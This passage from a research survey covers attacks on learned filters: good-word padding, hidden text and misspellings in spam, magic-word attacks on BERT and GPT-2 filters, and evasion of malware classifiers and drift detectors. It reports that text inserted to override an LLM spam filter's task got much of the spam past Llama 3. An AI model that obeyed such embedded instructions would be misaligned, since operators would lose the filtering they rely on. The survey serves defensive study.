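For "agenda", with s at 1% and h at 10%, this is N/11. The formula is the same for padded advertisements and dictionary-attack messages because the filter counts the word the same way in both. With a window of 250,000 spam messages, spammers can use "agenda" in about 22,700 messages before it stops helping them, and an attacker must plant the same number to make it neutral. With a window of 1,000, both numbers fall to the 91 calculated earlier. A shorter window therefore makes a good word stop helping spammers after fewer messages, and increases the influence of each planted message by the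 same factor.

Nelson found that the size of the training set made little difference to an attack's effect when attack mail made up the same percentage of the set. An attacker therefore needs about 20 messages against a filter trained on 2,000 and about 100 against one trained on 10,000. Stern and colleagues likewise expected padding to do the least harm to filters that had already trained on a lot of clean mail.

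A filter that updates quickly also recovers quickly from poisoning, so the attacker has to keep sending planted messages. This does little to help the victim of a focused attack, because the one message they need may arrive before the filter recovers.

Operators can ease the conflict by limiting what the filter learns from a single message or sender instead of slowing all learning. A cap on the number of words that count per training message barely affects ordinary advertisements but forces a dictionary attacker to send many more messages. Counting near-identical messages from one source only once would similarly hinder a focused attack until the attacker varied the wording and the source. RONI lets a filter learn quickly from messages that pass its test, provided the operator checks that it isn't excluding padded spam from training.

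Stern and colleagues proposed limiting the influence of words that strangers can guess by pulling their scores towards 0.5. Other words, such as the names of the recipient's friends, would keep their scores. This would weaken padding and dictionary attacks, which both depend on guessable words. The proposal resembles Graham's argument for personal filters and is likewise weak against someone who knows the recipient, such as a competitor who can predict most of a bid. It would also reduce accuracy on ordinary mail, but Stern and colleagues did not test by how much.

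Another option is an ensemble weighted by past performance. Nelson describes methods that do nearly as well over time as the best single member, without knowing in advance which one that will be. If one member learned from the past week and another from the past year, an attacker would have to poison both, while the member trained on the past week could still learn new padding. Evidence from outside the message text also helps, so poisoning the learned component of SpamAssassin would do less damage than poisoning SpamBayes, which has no other tests.

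## Hidden words in real email

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues modelled, every added word cost the spammer some sales. Real spammers can avoid most of that cost by hiding the words. Many emails use HTML, the language of web pages, which lets the sender set the colour, size and position of text. A mail program applies this formatting when it displays the message, so the recipient can't see white words on a white background. A filter that only strips out the formatting codes still reads those words along with the rest of the text.

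If the pill seller hides "agenda" and "minutes" in this way, the example filter still scores the message at −0.92 and delivers it, but the recipient sees only the advertisement. Adding more hidden words takes the spammer almost no effort, so spreading the weights evenly offers little protection.

### Comparing what the filter reads with what the recipient sees

*Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) looked for hidden text in an archive of spam that Bruce Guenter collected with trap addresses. The archive keeps each message exactly as it arrived, which matters because forwarding a message can alter its HTML.

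Betts and colleagues started with 8,255,071 messages from 2003 to 2018. They excluded the about 60% that had no HTML to display and so could not use it to hide text. They also excluded messages that load images from the sender's server, since those images may have changed or disappeared, as well as messages in languages other than English, messages with encoding errors, and messages with sections that only certain Microsoft programs display. That left 1,207,286 messages.

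For each of these, a program made two lists of words. It produced the first by removing all formatting codes and comments from the source, as a simple filter might. For the second, it displayed the message in a web browser, took a screenshot and extracted the words with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text. If F is the set of words in the first list and R the set in the second, the Jaccard distance between them is

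1 − |F ∩ R| / |F ∪ R|

The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, if an advertisement shows "cheap pills order now" and hides "agenda" and "minutes", F has six words and R has four of them, so the distance is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33.

Betts and colleagues then drew messages from every year, from five levels of distance and from five levels of HTML length, so that the sample would include many kinds of concealment. After they discarded messages that had not displayed properly or were not in English, 984 remained. They inspected these by hand and checked the source wherever the two lists differed, because some differences were only OCR errors. They found hidden text in 370.

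| Type of concealment | What the sender hides | Messages | Of these, messages with another type too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added paragraphs | Blocks of text, such as passages from books or web pages | 214 | 43 |
| Disrupted words | Extra characters inside words typical of spam | 186 | 47 |
| Inserted words | Whole words in the middle of sentences | 23 | 15 |

Added paragraphs most closely resemble the good word attacks in the laboratory. In one message from July 2007, the recipient sees 14 words and a link, but the source also contains well over a hundred words in white text, apparently fragments of a book about software design. "Java" and "api" might be strong good words in a programmer's personal filter, but for most recipients the spammer would have to rely on the ordinary English around them.

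Disrupted words are readable to a person but not to the filter, which sees "pills" as fragments such as "pi" and "lls" that may never have occurred in its training mail. The message loses the +3.69 for "pills" without gaining any good words, so the technique helps the spammer even against a filter with no negative weights.

Inserted words break up phrases, which could affect a filter that scores sequences of words, as CRM114 does. Betts and colleagues found no inserted words after 2011. They suggest that the method worked less well than other methods or took too much manual effort, but 23 messages are too few to tell.

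The average distance was 0.22 for messages with hidden text and 0.07 for the rest. A program could not reliably find disrupted words from the distance alone. If a message has 100 different words and the sender splits one of them into three fragments, the distance is only 0.04, which is below the average for messages without hidden text.

### How common hidden text is

The 370 messages make up 37.6% of the sample, but this figure can't be used to estimate how much spam hides text, because the sampling deliberately favoured unusual messages. Even if 37.6% of all the archive's HTML messages contained hidden text, the share of all its spam would be about 15%, because most of the spam had no HTML. The balance between the types is also uncertain, because sampling by distance and length probably brought in more messages with long hidden passages than a random draw would have. The study also can't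 show whether hiding text helped, because the trap addresses accepted everything.

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, gives a better idea of prevalence. It examined 386 phishing emails that people reported to Signal Spam, a French organisation, in 2024. In 59 of them (15.3%), the sender had hidden meaningful text, often copied from order confirmations, news articles or Wikipedia. If the sample were random, the true share would probably lie between 12% and 19%, but people can report only the messages they notice, so the sample may over-represent phishing that got past a filter. Long strings of invisible random characters appeared in 58 emails, some of which also contained hidden meaningful text.

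Dalmiere and colleagues also ran the emails through SpamAssassin to see which tricks were associated with lower spam scores. Hidden meaningful text was associated with a higher score, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. This is weak evidence that good words don't work, because the researchers describe updating SpamAssassin's rules but not training its learned component. Without training, that component has no word weights for hidden text to exploit.

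Much larger collections exist, but the largest recent study did not count hidden text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. They wrote that these emails routinely contain invisible text, which they removed before the analysis to study what victims see. In their one example, a button reads "Download SSA Document", but its source has the digits "33191" between the visible characters.

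### Reports from security companies

Companies that sell email filters see far more mail than researchers do, but they choose which figures to publish and have an interest in making threats look serious and their products effective. Microsoft (2021) listed text hidden from users among the techniques prominent in recent attacks. In January 2025, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported without giving figures that "hidden text salting" had increased in the second half of 2024.

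In one of the report's examples, hidden French words in an English phishing email impersonating the retailer Harbor Freight led Microsoft's Exchange Online Protection to label the message as French. A wrong language label could let a message past rules written for English, but the report does not establish that this email reached an inbox because of its label.

A follow-up by Cisco Talos, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes hidden text that sounds like everyday commercial mail. A fake PayPal message hid the sentence "Great news, we've got your order". Another message, impersonating a health insurer, hid a line about soup recipes. Even without knowing any filter's weights, these senders could guess that such phrases are common in legitimate mail.

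Microsoft (2025) described a campaign from August 2025 in which attackers sent an image file whose source contained an invisible business chart and a long series of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares". A script in the file decoded the words into instructions for opening a phishing site. Although they look like good words, their main purpose was to disguise the script. The campaign was small, and Microsoft says its filter blocked it using other evidence, including a link to a known phishing domain.

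In the largest documented case, Microsoft (2026) found business-loan advertisements with an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". The character came from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. Microsoft's detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Apart from weekends, when there were almost no matches, the daily count stayed high until 15 May, with a peak of 2.37 million on 26 February, and then fell sharply.

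Microsoft says it detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, an average of roughly 92 million a day. On its busiest day, the loan campaign would have equaled about 2.6% of that average.

Microsoft says that over 99% of the loan messages triggered defences that did not depend on finding the invisible character, such as checks on senders and links. The company is describing its own product and does not say how many messages reached inboxes. If this account is accurate, the trick added little against that filter, though it may have worked better against others. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation could help their mail get through. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system classifies messages the same way with or without the invisible characters.

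### Classifying the message as displayed

If the filter scores only the text that the recipient can see, hidden good words have no effect, and words split up by hidden text become whole again. The spammer can still add visible words, but these drive readers away.

The simplest way to do this is to delete hidden text from the source before scoring. Invisible characters are easy to delete because each has a known character code, but other hidden text is harder to find. Of the 370 messages in the concealment study, 264 used text whose colour was close to its background and 218 used tiny text, often in combination. One line of HTML does not always show whether its text is visible, since text can inherit its colour from the section around it or lie on top of another coloured element. Deleting only the text that the source explicitly marks as hidden would therefore leave much of the hidden text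 in place.

The alternative is to display the message and extract its text with OCR, as Betts and colleagues did for their research. Hossary and Tomasin (2025) tested this as a defence in *VBSF*. They used 4,009 legitimate and 3,800 spam messages from public collections, and altered a few by hand to include hidden words and similar tricks. They then trained the same types of classifier on the HTML source and on the OCR text.

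| Classifier | Accuracy on HTML source | Accuracy on displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 94% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 96% |
| Decision tree | 95% | 97% |
| AdaBoost | 96% | 96% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89% | 91% |

Displayed text never gave worse results than the source files, but most of the gains were small. Hidden words may not explain them, because the source files also contained formatting codes, and removing these codes may account for part of the improvement. Hossary and Tomasin did not report separate results for messages with hidden text, which would have been a more direct test.

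Their full system, which also uses a neural network to analyze the message's appearance, was 98.3% accurate, with a reported false positive rate of 1.2% and false negative rate of 0.5%. These rates are apparently shares of all mail, since the three figures add up to 100%. If about half the test mail was legitimate, the system blocked roughly 2.3% of legitimate messages, which is a lot for a mail service.

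OCR can also read text inside pictures, and 47% of the phishing emails in the French sample used pictures for their main message. But it takes much more computation than reading the source, and Betts and colleagues doubted that a filter could run it on every message as it arrives. Microsoft says its filter can take a picture of a message and apply OCR, but doesn't say how often it does.

The same message may also be displayed in different ways. Some HTML shows different content in different mail programs, and the sender can replace an image on a server after the filter has checked it. Loading such an image gives the sender the feedback that Graham-Cumming used against POPFile.

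Training on displayed text would also stop an attacker from hiding a dictionary attack inside an ordinary-looking advertisement.

### Legitimate mail that hides text

Hidden text can itself be evidence of spam. Cisco Talos searched a month of mail from August 2025 for codes commonly used to hide text and found them much more often in spam than in legitimate mail. It published the result as a chart without exact figures. Customers had reclassified all of these messages, so they were not a random sample of what people receive.

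Legitimate mail uses these codes too. Newsletters hide a line of preview text that appears beside the subject in the inbox. Many contain one layout for phones and another for larger screens, and hide whichever the reader doesn't need. Marketing mail also contains invisible images that let the sender record when someone opens it. The rare characters in the loan campaign also form part of the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft's first detection rule caught messages containing those emojis until its researchers added an exception.

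A filter that compares words instead of searching for hiding codes would avoid some of these mistakes. If a newsletter's phone and main layouts contain the same words, hiding one layout doesn't change the set of visible words, so the Jaccard distance does not increase. Hidden preview text would still increase the distance if its words didn't also appear in the visible text.

Suppose hidden text occurs in 15% of spam and 5% of ham. Its presence then has a weight of log 3, or +1.10. This would raise the score of the pill advertisement with hidden "agenda" and "minutes" from −0.92 to +0.18, just enough to block it. The spammer could get it through again by hiding one more good word. A heavier penalty would stop more spam but also more newsletters. Deleting the hidden words before scoring returns the advertisement's score to +3.69 without a penalty, and the filter can still score a newsletter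 by the text its readers see.

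## Neural networks and language models as spam filters

Scoring only the text that a message displays defeats hidden words, but a spammer can still add visible ones. Most of the filters described so far ignore context, so they can't detect that "agenda" is out of place in an advertisement for pills. Neural networks can use context, so in principle they could ignore such padding or even count it as evidence of spam.

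In a filter that adds up weights, "agenda" adds −2.30 to the score of any message containing it. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers and combines these lists in several steps, so the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A convolutional network detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the message in order and keeps a running summary. A transformer, the design behind BERT and the GPT models, recalculates each token's numbers from those of other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves.

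A neural filter can learn that "agenda" indicates ham next to "Tuesday" and "attached" but means nothing next to "pills". But training only rewards it for classifying the training mail correctly. If that mail contains no spam padded with such words, a filter that treats "agenda" as a sign of ham everywhere makes no more mistakes on it than one that checks the context.

### The magic word attack

In 2021, Wang, Zhang and colleagues published a way of finding good words that became known as the magic word attack. According to Tang and Li's *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), the attack starts with a support vector machine that represents each message by one number per word. The number is higher if the word is frequent in the message and lower if many other messages contain it. The attack changes these numbers in small steps, each in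 the direction that lowers the spam score fastest, until the filter would deliver the message.

The result is a list of numbers that may not match any real text. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the words whose numbers had changed most and kept those that occurred only in ham. Adding these words to spam has roughly the same effect as changing the numbers.

For a linear filter, this method finds much the same words as Lowd and Meek's search. If the score is w·x + b, the direction that lowers it fastest is −w for every message, so the words whose numbers rise most are those with the most negative weights. In a neural network, that direction differs from one message to the next, so a word that helps one advertisement get past the filter may not help another.

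*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a follow-up study in 2022 used the attack to get more than 90% of its altered spam past conventional classifiers.

### Magic words against GPT-2 and BERT

Tang and Li tested whether magic words chosen with a support vector machine would also work against GPT-2 and BERT, two language models they had trained further on labelled mail. One of their collections was Enron, which combines mail from employees of the American energy company with spam from other sources. They added 11 magic words to each spam message, either as a list or in a sentence written to include them, and varied their position. The table shows the share of Enron spam that the filters missed.

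| Position of the added text | GPT-2, loose words | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, loose words | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
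| End | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Tang and Li suggest that the position matters because the models interpret later text in light of what came before, but a simpler explanation is that their filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message. The added sentence has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, so it takes up at least 34 tokens. When it came first, the filters read none of the advertisement. Text added after the first or second sentence would also have pushed some of the advertisement past the limit, while text added at the end of a long message was never read.

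The experiment therefore can't show whether good words would fool these models if their input also included the advertisement. It confirms that putting the padding first defeats a filter that reads only the beginning of a message, as seemed likely for the compression filter that Jorgensen and colleagues attacked. Both BERT and GPT-2 can read at least 512 tokens, so the 32-token limit was a choice, though processing more tokens takes more computation.

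The magic words were also unusually good. They included "kaminski" and "enrononline", which hardly anyone outside Enron would use. Because all the legitimate mail came from one company and the spam came from elsewhere, a filter could do well just by recognising Enron's mail. A spammer writing to Enron could have guessed the company's name, but probably not most of the list. The pattern was the same on Ling-Spam, where the magic words included "phonetic" and "workshop", though a spammer who knew that the recipients were linguists could have guessed these more easily.

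Tang and Li expected adding sentences to work better than adding individual words, because language models take word order into account. Adding sentences worked better after the message's first sentence, but results were mixed at other positions.

They also trained each model on one collection and tested it on another. This is a test of distribution drift, although they call it a poisoning attack, because nobody had tampered with the training data. GPT-2's accuracy was 78% when trained on Ling-Spam and tested on Enron, and 76% in the other direction, compared with about 99% on mail from the collection it had trained on. BERT's accuracy was only 31% when trained on Enron email and tested on text messages. It caught all the spam but also blocked 80% of the legitimate texts. Pretraining on large amounts of general text did not make these models immune to a change in vocabulary and style.

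### Added sentences compared with other changes

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can provide a better comparison in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. They tested six neural filters, five of which read up to 350 words of each message. The sixth was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They chose which words to change using the spam score an LSTM filter gave each word on its own. The table shows the filters' accuracy on Enron mail after four kinds of change.

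| Filter | No change | Ham sentence added to spam | Words replaced by synonyms | Characters inserted into words | Words replaced by an unknown word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 79.9% | 76.3% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 98.4% | 91.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 81.1% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
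| Transformer | 97.2% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 92.2% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 55.4% |

Adding a ham-like sentence did little damage to five of the filters. The test changed only the spam, which made up about half of the mail, so the feed-forward network's 7.2-point drop in overall accuracy means that roughly another 15% of the spam got through. Almost no additional spam got past the plain LSTM. The 59.3% reported for the convolutional network is probably a mistake, because the paper's text describes all the models as highly resilient to this attack, and the same table repeats one filter's results under another filter's name.

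Damaging the words of the message did far more harm. Accuracy fell by 10 to 43 points when the researchers inserted characters into telling words or replaced them with a word outside the filter's vocabulary. For a filter with a fixed list of whole words, the two changes have much the same effect, because a misspelling such as "pxills" is not on the list. DistilBERT breaks unfamiliar words into shorter pieces instead, but this didn't protect it. The LSTM's accuracy fell sharply partly because the attack had used an LSTM to choose which words to change.

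This comparison favours the word changes, which altered 3% of all the words in the collection, while the padding was a single sentence. The word changes also affected legitimate messages, which a spammer cannot alter. Readers cannot tell how much of the lost accuracy was missed spam, because the paper uses "false positive" both for blocked legitimate messages and for spam that got through.

Even so, the pattern is the reverse of what Sen and Can found with Ozkan in 2019, using naive Bayes and support vector machines. In that study, added and substituted words reduced accuracy considerably, while disguised words had little effect. The difference may mean that neural filters are harder to evade by adding words but depend more on recognising particular words, although the two studies used different attacks.

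Hotoğlu and colleagues also added spam-like sentences to legitimate mail. Accuracy dropped to 86% for the LSTM, 76% for DistilBERT and 56% for the transformer, much lower than when they added ham-like sentences to spam. These filters evidently gave more weight to signs of spam than to signs of ham. This makes padding less effective, as it does in the filters without negative weights, but it also makes the filters more likely to block a legitimate message that quotes an advertisement.

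Other studies found that disguising words was effective. In 2018, Gao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of neural filters on Enron mail from 99% to 40% by changing individual characters. In *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020), nearly perfect classifiers lost about half their accuracy when the test messages contained characters that were rare or absent in the training mail.

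### Correcting the spelling before scoring

A filter could limit the damage from misspelled words by correcting them before it scores the message. Kulal and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with one program that corrects spelling and another that splits words run together, such as "travelagency". They trained five types of classifier on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and older Enron mail, with and without these two steps.

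They then used four attack programs to change characters in 498 phishing emails until the classifier accepted them or the attack failed. They cleaned the altered emails and classified them again. After spelling correction, a small neural network recognised 89% of the emails that one program, DeepWordBug, had used to fool it. With basic cleaning only, it recognised 18%.

These percentages leave out the emails the attack failed to disguise. DeepWordBug fooled the network trained on corrected text more often, with a success rate of 95% instead of 69%, so there were more emails to recover. The table uses the study's counts to show the share of all 498 emails that the network would have caught in the end, assuming it still caught those the attack failed to disguise.

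| Attack | Basic cleaning | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 40% | 78% |
| The researchers' own attack | 49% | 79% |
| TextBugger | 60% | 57% |
| Pruthi | 87% | 83% |

Measured this way, correction helped a lot against two attacks and hurt slightly against the other two. The attack programs also worked against the classifier alone, whereas a spammer would face the correction program too. A spammer who could test the complete filter would keep only the misspellings that the correction program failed to repair.

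In a test on later emails, correction raised the share of phishing that the network caught from 90% to 93%, but the reported precision implies that the share of legitimate mail it blocked also rose, from about 3.6% to 5.5%. This may be partly because a correction program can turn an unusual name or technical term into a different word.

The same test suggests how these classifiers' performance changes over time. With basic cleaning, the network's F1 score was 99.2% on mail from the training period and 86.6% on phishing from 2015 to 2024 mixed with Enron mail from 2001 and 2002. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that old ham and new phishing make a questionable test set because the classifier can use signs of a message's age to tell them apart.

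Spelling correction does nothing about good words, which are already spelled correctly. Kulal and colleagues did not test padding, and the way their best classifiers represent a message may make it more effective. They use Word2Vec, a method that gives words with similar contexts similar lists of numbers, and then average the lists for all the words in a message. If logistic regression scores that average, the result is

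s = b + (1/n) Σᵢ w·vᵢ

where vᵢ is the list for word i, w contains the weights and n is the number of words. The product w·vᵢ acts as a fixed weight for each word, so this filter doesn't use context at all, and every added word reduces the influence of the others. Suppose that "pills" has a weight of 3.69 and b is −1. On its own, it gives a score of 2.69, and the filter blocks the message. Three added words with a weight of exactly zero bring the score down to 3.69/4 − 1, or −0.08, and the message gets through. Graham's "onion" would have made no difference to a filter that adds up weights, but it would help against this one.

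Another defence is to train the filter on altered messages, as Lowd and Meek did with padded spam. Kulal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mehdi Gholampour and Verma in which such training raised the F1 score of a BERT phishing filter from 86.2% to 91.7%.

### Spam written by a language model

A spammer can also have a language model rewrite the whole advertisement, which may lower the score more than padding does. If the new version of a 50-word advertisement lowers the average weight of its words by 0.1, the score falls by 5, slightly more than if the spammer had added "agenda" and "minutes". No single word stands out, and the text still reads naturally, unlike the output of Karlberger and colleagues' synonym program. Retraining is also harder, because the evidence is spread over many ordinary words that legitimate mail uses too.

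How much this happens in practice is less clear. Kulal and colleagues report results from two 2023 studies, both of that year's chatbots. In *ChatGPT: A Threat to Spam Filtering Systems*, Utaliyeva and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. In the other study, by Roy and colleagues, phishing emails written by ChatGPT, Claude and Bard escaped detection in more than 70% of tests.

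Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages and ran them through the six filters they had trained on Enron mail. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly. The other five classified between 32% and 46% correctly, worse than guessing. The researchers consider this the most damaging of all their attacks, but the spam GPT-3.5 wrote was hardly disguised. One published example congratulates the reader on winning a free holiday in the Maldives, and another promises half-price goods and a free phone. GPT-3.5 wrote the legitimate messages too, so the filters' errors were not all missed spam.

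The age of the training mail is a more likely cause. Enron's employees wrote their messages about twenty years before GPT-3.5 generated its messages, in a different style and about different things. The researchers had no recent messages written by people, so they could not separate the effect of machine writing from this drift. DistilBERT may have done better because it had already learned from a wide range of other text. It was the strongest filter here but one of the weakest when words were misspelled, so a single robustness score would not describe it well.

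Kulal and colleagues got much better results with phishing emails from GPT-4o and Llama 3, both released in 2024. Their small neural network recognised 98% of the emails with basic cleaning and 100% with spelling correction, while logistic regression on word frequencies caught 67% and 73%, respectively. Across the 15 combinations of classifier and text representation, spelling correction improved nine and made six worse, with accuracy falling from 93% to 47% in one case. Machine-written emails contain few spelling mistakes, so these differences probably come from retraining the classifiers on altered text.

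This test was small and probably too easy. The researchers generated about 300 emails and kept the 88 that looked most like phishing. They included no legitimate mail, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The emails also impersonated well-known brands, as did many phishing emails in the training data. A language model can reword such a message, but the message must still name the brand and ask the reader to do something.

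The filters in these tests used only the text of the messages. Rewriting a message doesn't change the sender's address or the site a link leads to, so a filter that also checks those, as EvoMail does, has evidence that a change in vocabulary doesn't affect.

### Language models that classify without training

A language model can also act as a filter without further training. The operator describes the task in words, sometimes with a few labelled examples, and the model answers "spam" or "ham". Such a filter has no word counts that an attacker could poison through the incoming mail, and it can't go out of date the way a list of 500 words can. But it doesn't learn from users' reports unless the operator adds examples or trains it.

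Si and Wu (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT for Spam Email Detection*, found that ChatGPT did significantly worse than trained neural networks on a large English collection but did better on a Chinese collection with little training data. Labonne and Moran (2023) trained a version of the language model Flan-T5 on spam, and it also performed well with few labelled examples. This could help against a new campaign, when users have labelled only a few of its messages.

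Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on two spam collections. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases made without regard to the filter's responses got no more than 1% of the spam past either model. Rewriting that adapted to those responses got 25% to 52% past GPT-4o and 61% to 75% past Llama 3. Passive and active attacks on the Hotmail filters differed in a similar way, although the passive attack almost never worked against the language models.

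Some of these successes are less useful to a spammer than they appear. Sultana and colleagues found that many of the versions that fooled Llama 3 were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. If a message no longer contains the offer, ham may be the correct label.

Unlike filters that count words, filters of this kind may also treat text in a message as instructions. Adding text meant to override the filter's task got 38% of the spam in one collection and 67% in the other past Llama 3, but less than 1% past GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training to prioritise the operator's instructions over text from users. Models released since 2024 may be better or worse at both recognising rewritten spam and writing it.

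## Malware detectors that watch for drift

Attackers can add harmless features to malicious software, or malware, just as spammers can add good words to spam. A learned malware detector scores a file by features such as its size, the text strings in it and the system functions it calls. An attacker who changes these features has to keep the program working. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that changing an arbitrary byte can make a program crash. But adding strings to the end of the file does not affect what the program does, and it is about as easy as adding hidden text to spam.

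### Strings from a video game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019) describes how the security company's researchers got malware past the antivirus product of Cylance, which BlackBerry owned. The product turned 7,000 features of a file into a score from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless), and many of the features depended on strings. It also had a short list of approved programs, which included an online game. The researchers guessed that training had biased the model towards the game's strings, so they appended those strings to malware. The score of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, rose from −852 to 999. The same method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

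BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was not a universal bypass, because it defeated only one component of the product and only in certain circumstances. The company added checks against tampering, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, and changed the model to detect when some features had disproportionate influence. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the trick had worked half the time in Cylance's own tests. The center expected no easy solution, since attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable.

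### Two ways to measure drift

Malware also changes over time without any attack on a particular detector, and security researchers call all such changes concept drift. A drift detector is a second program that measures how much each new file differs from the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual files, block any malware among them, and can use the new labels to retrain the classifier. Labels are scarce, and this method needs fewer of them. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day.

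Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, describe a detector based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each pair of files. If d is the distance between the compressed versions of two files, the penalty is proportional to

d² if the files belong to the same class, and max(0, m − d)² if they do not.

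The penalty pulls files of the same class together and pushes files of different classes at least m apart. CADE then finds the centre of each class by averaging its training files. For a new file at distance dᵢ from the centre of class i, it calculates

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − median distance in class i| / MADᵢ

MADᵢ measures how much the distances in that class usually vary. The file's drift score is its lowest Aᵢ, so a high score means the file is unusual for every class. The developers treat a score above 3.5 as a sign of drift.

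Researchers tested CADE by training it on seven families of Android malware and checking whether it could pick out an eighth, leaving out a different family each time. Its average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for an earlier detector, Transcend. In another test, they applied a classifier to a newer collection of apps, and its F1 score was only 0.70. Retraining the classifier with labels for 150 apps chosen by CADE raised the score to 0.92, compared with 0.74 when Transcend chose the 150 apps.

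Transcend (Jordaney et al., 2017) can use any measure of how dissimilar a file is to a class, but a poor choice hurts its results. In the test on malware families, CADE's developers used the classifier's output probability as the measure, so the test may understate how well Transcend can perform. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) argues that CADE's autoencoder can miss changes that matter to the classifier because it is independent of the classifier.

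Transcendent, Barbero and colleagues' improved version of Transcend, checks how unusual a file is for the class the classifier predicted. With a linear classifier, for example, files close to the boundary between the classes count as unusual. The file's p-value for a class is the share of that class's training files that are at least as unusual as the new file. Its credibility is its p-value for the predicted class, and its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. If a file has p-values of 0.32 for harmless software and 0.08 for malware, and the classifier calls it harmless, its credibility is 0.32 and its confidence is 0.92.

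Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. On its own, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. When Transcendent set aside the predictions it rated unreliable, about 26 a day, two of its three versions kept the F1 score for the remaining predictions above 0.8 for two years. The classifier alone would have missed every malicious app that these two versions set aside.

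These apps came from an archive, so nobody had designed them to get past Transcendent. CADE's developers explicitly left attacks on their detector to future work.

### Getting past the classifier and the drift detector

In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot tested such attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The defender classified files with a small neural network and detected drift with either CADE or Transcendent. Each month, analysts inspected the 500 most drifted files and blocked any malware among them. To evade detection, a malicious file therefore had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the top 500.

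The attackers had a random 10% of the defender's original training files but no access to its models. They used those files to train a substitute for either the classifier or CADE's autoencoder. They then used the substitute classifier to search for a change that made malware appear harmless, or the substitute autoencoder to search for one that moved malware towards the centre of the harmless class. In both cases they applied the same change to all malware, much as a spammer adds the same list of good words to every message.

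The attackers only increased feature values, to keep the malware working. For Windows files, they could change 17 of 2,381 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. For Android apps, they could change any of the 16,978 features from absent to present, but they chose from the 200 or 1,000 most informative. The table shows how often the changes fooled the classifier without a drift detector. The large autoencoder compressed each file to 128 numbers and the small one to eight.

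| Limit on the change | Substitute classifier | Large substitute autoencoder | Small substitute autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 | 77.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| Windows, 0.5 | 97.6% | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| Windows, 0.75 | 100% | nearly 100% | 95.4% |
| Windows, 1 | 100% | nearly 100% | 95.6% |
| Android, 50 of 200 features | 72.1% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Android, 100 of 200 features | 74.3% | 71.6% | 73.6% |
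| Android, 200 of 1,000 features | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Android, 500 of 1,000 features | 98.9% | 94.9% | 95.4% |

Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. With CADE added, making an already large change larger could lower the success rate, which fell faster for changes found with the substitute classifier. On Android apps, two of the three attacks were less successful when they changed 100 features instead of 50. Success could rise again when the attackers changed 200 features chosen from the larger set of 1,000, which gave them more useful features to pick from. Yang, Lie and Papernot published these joint success rates only as charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

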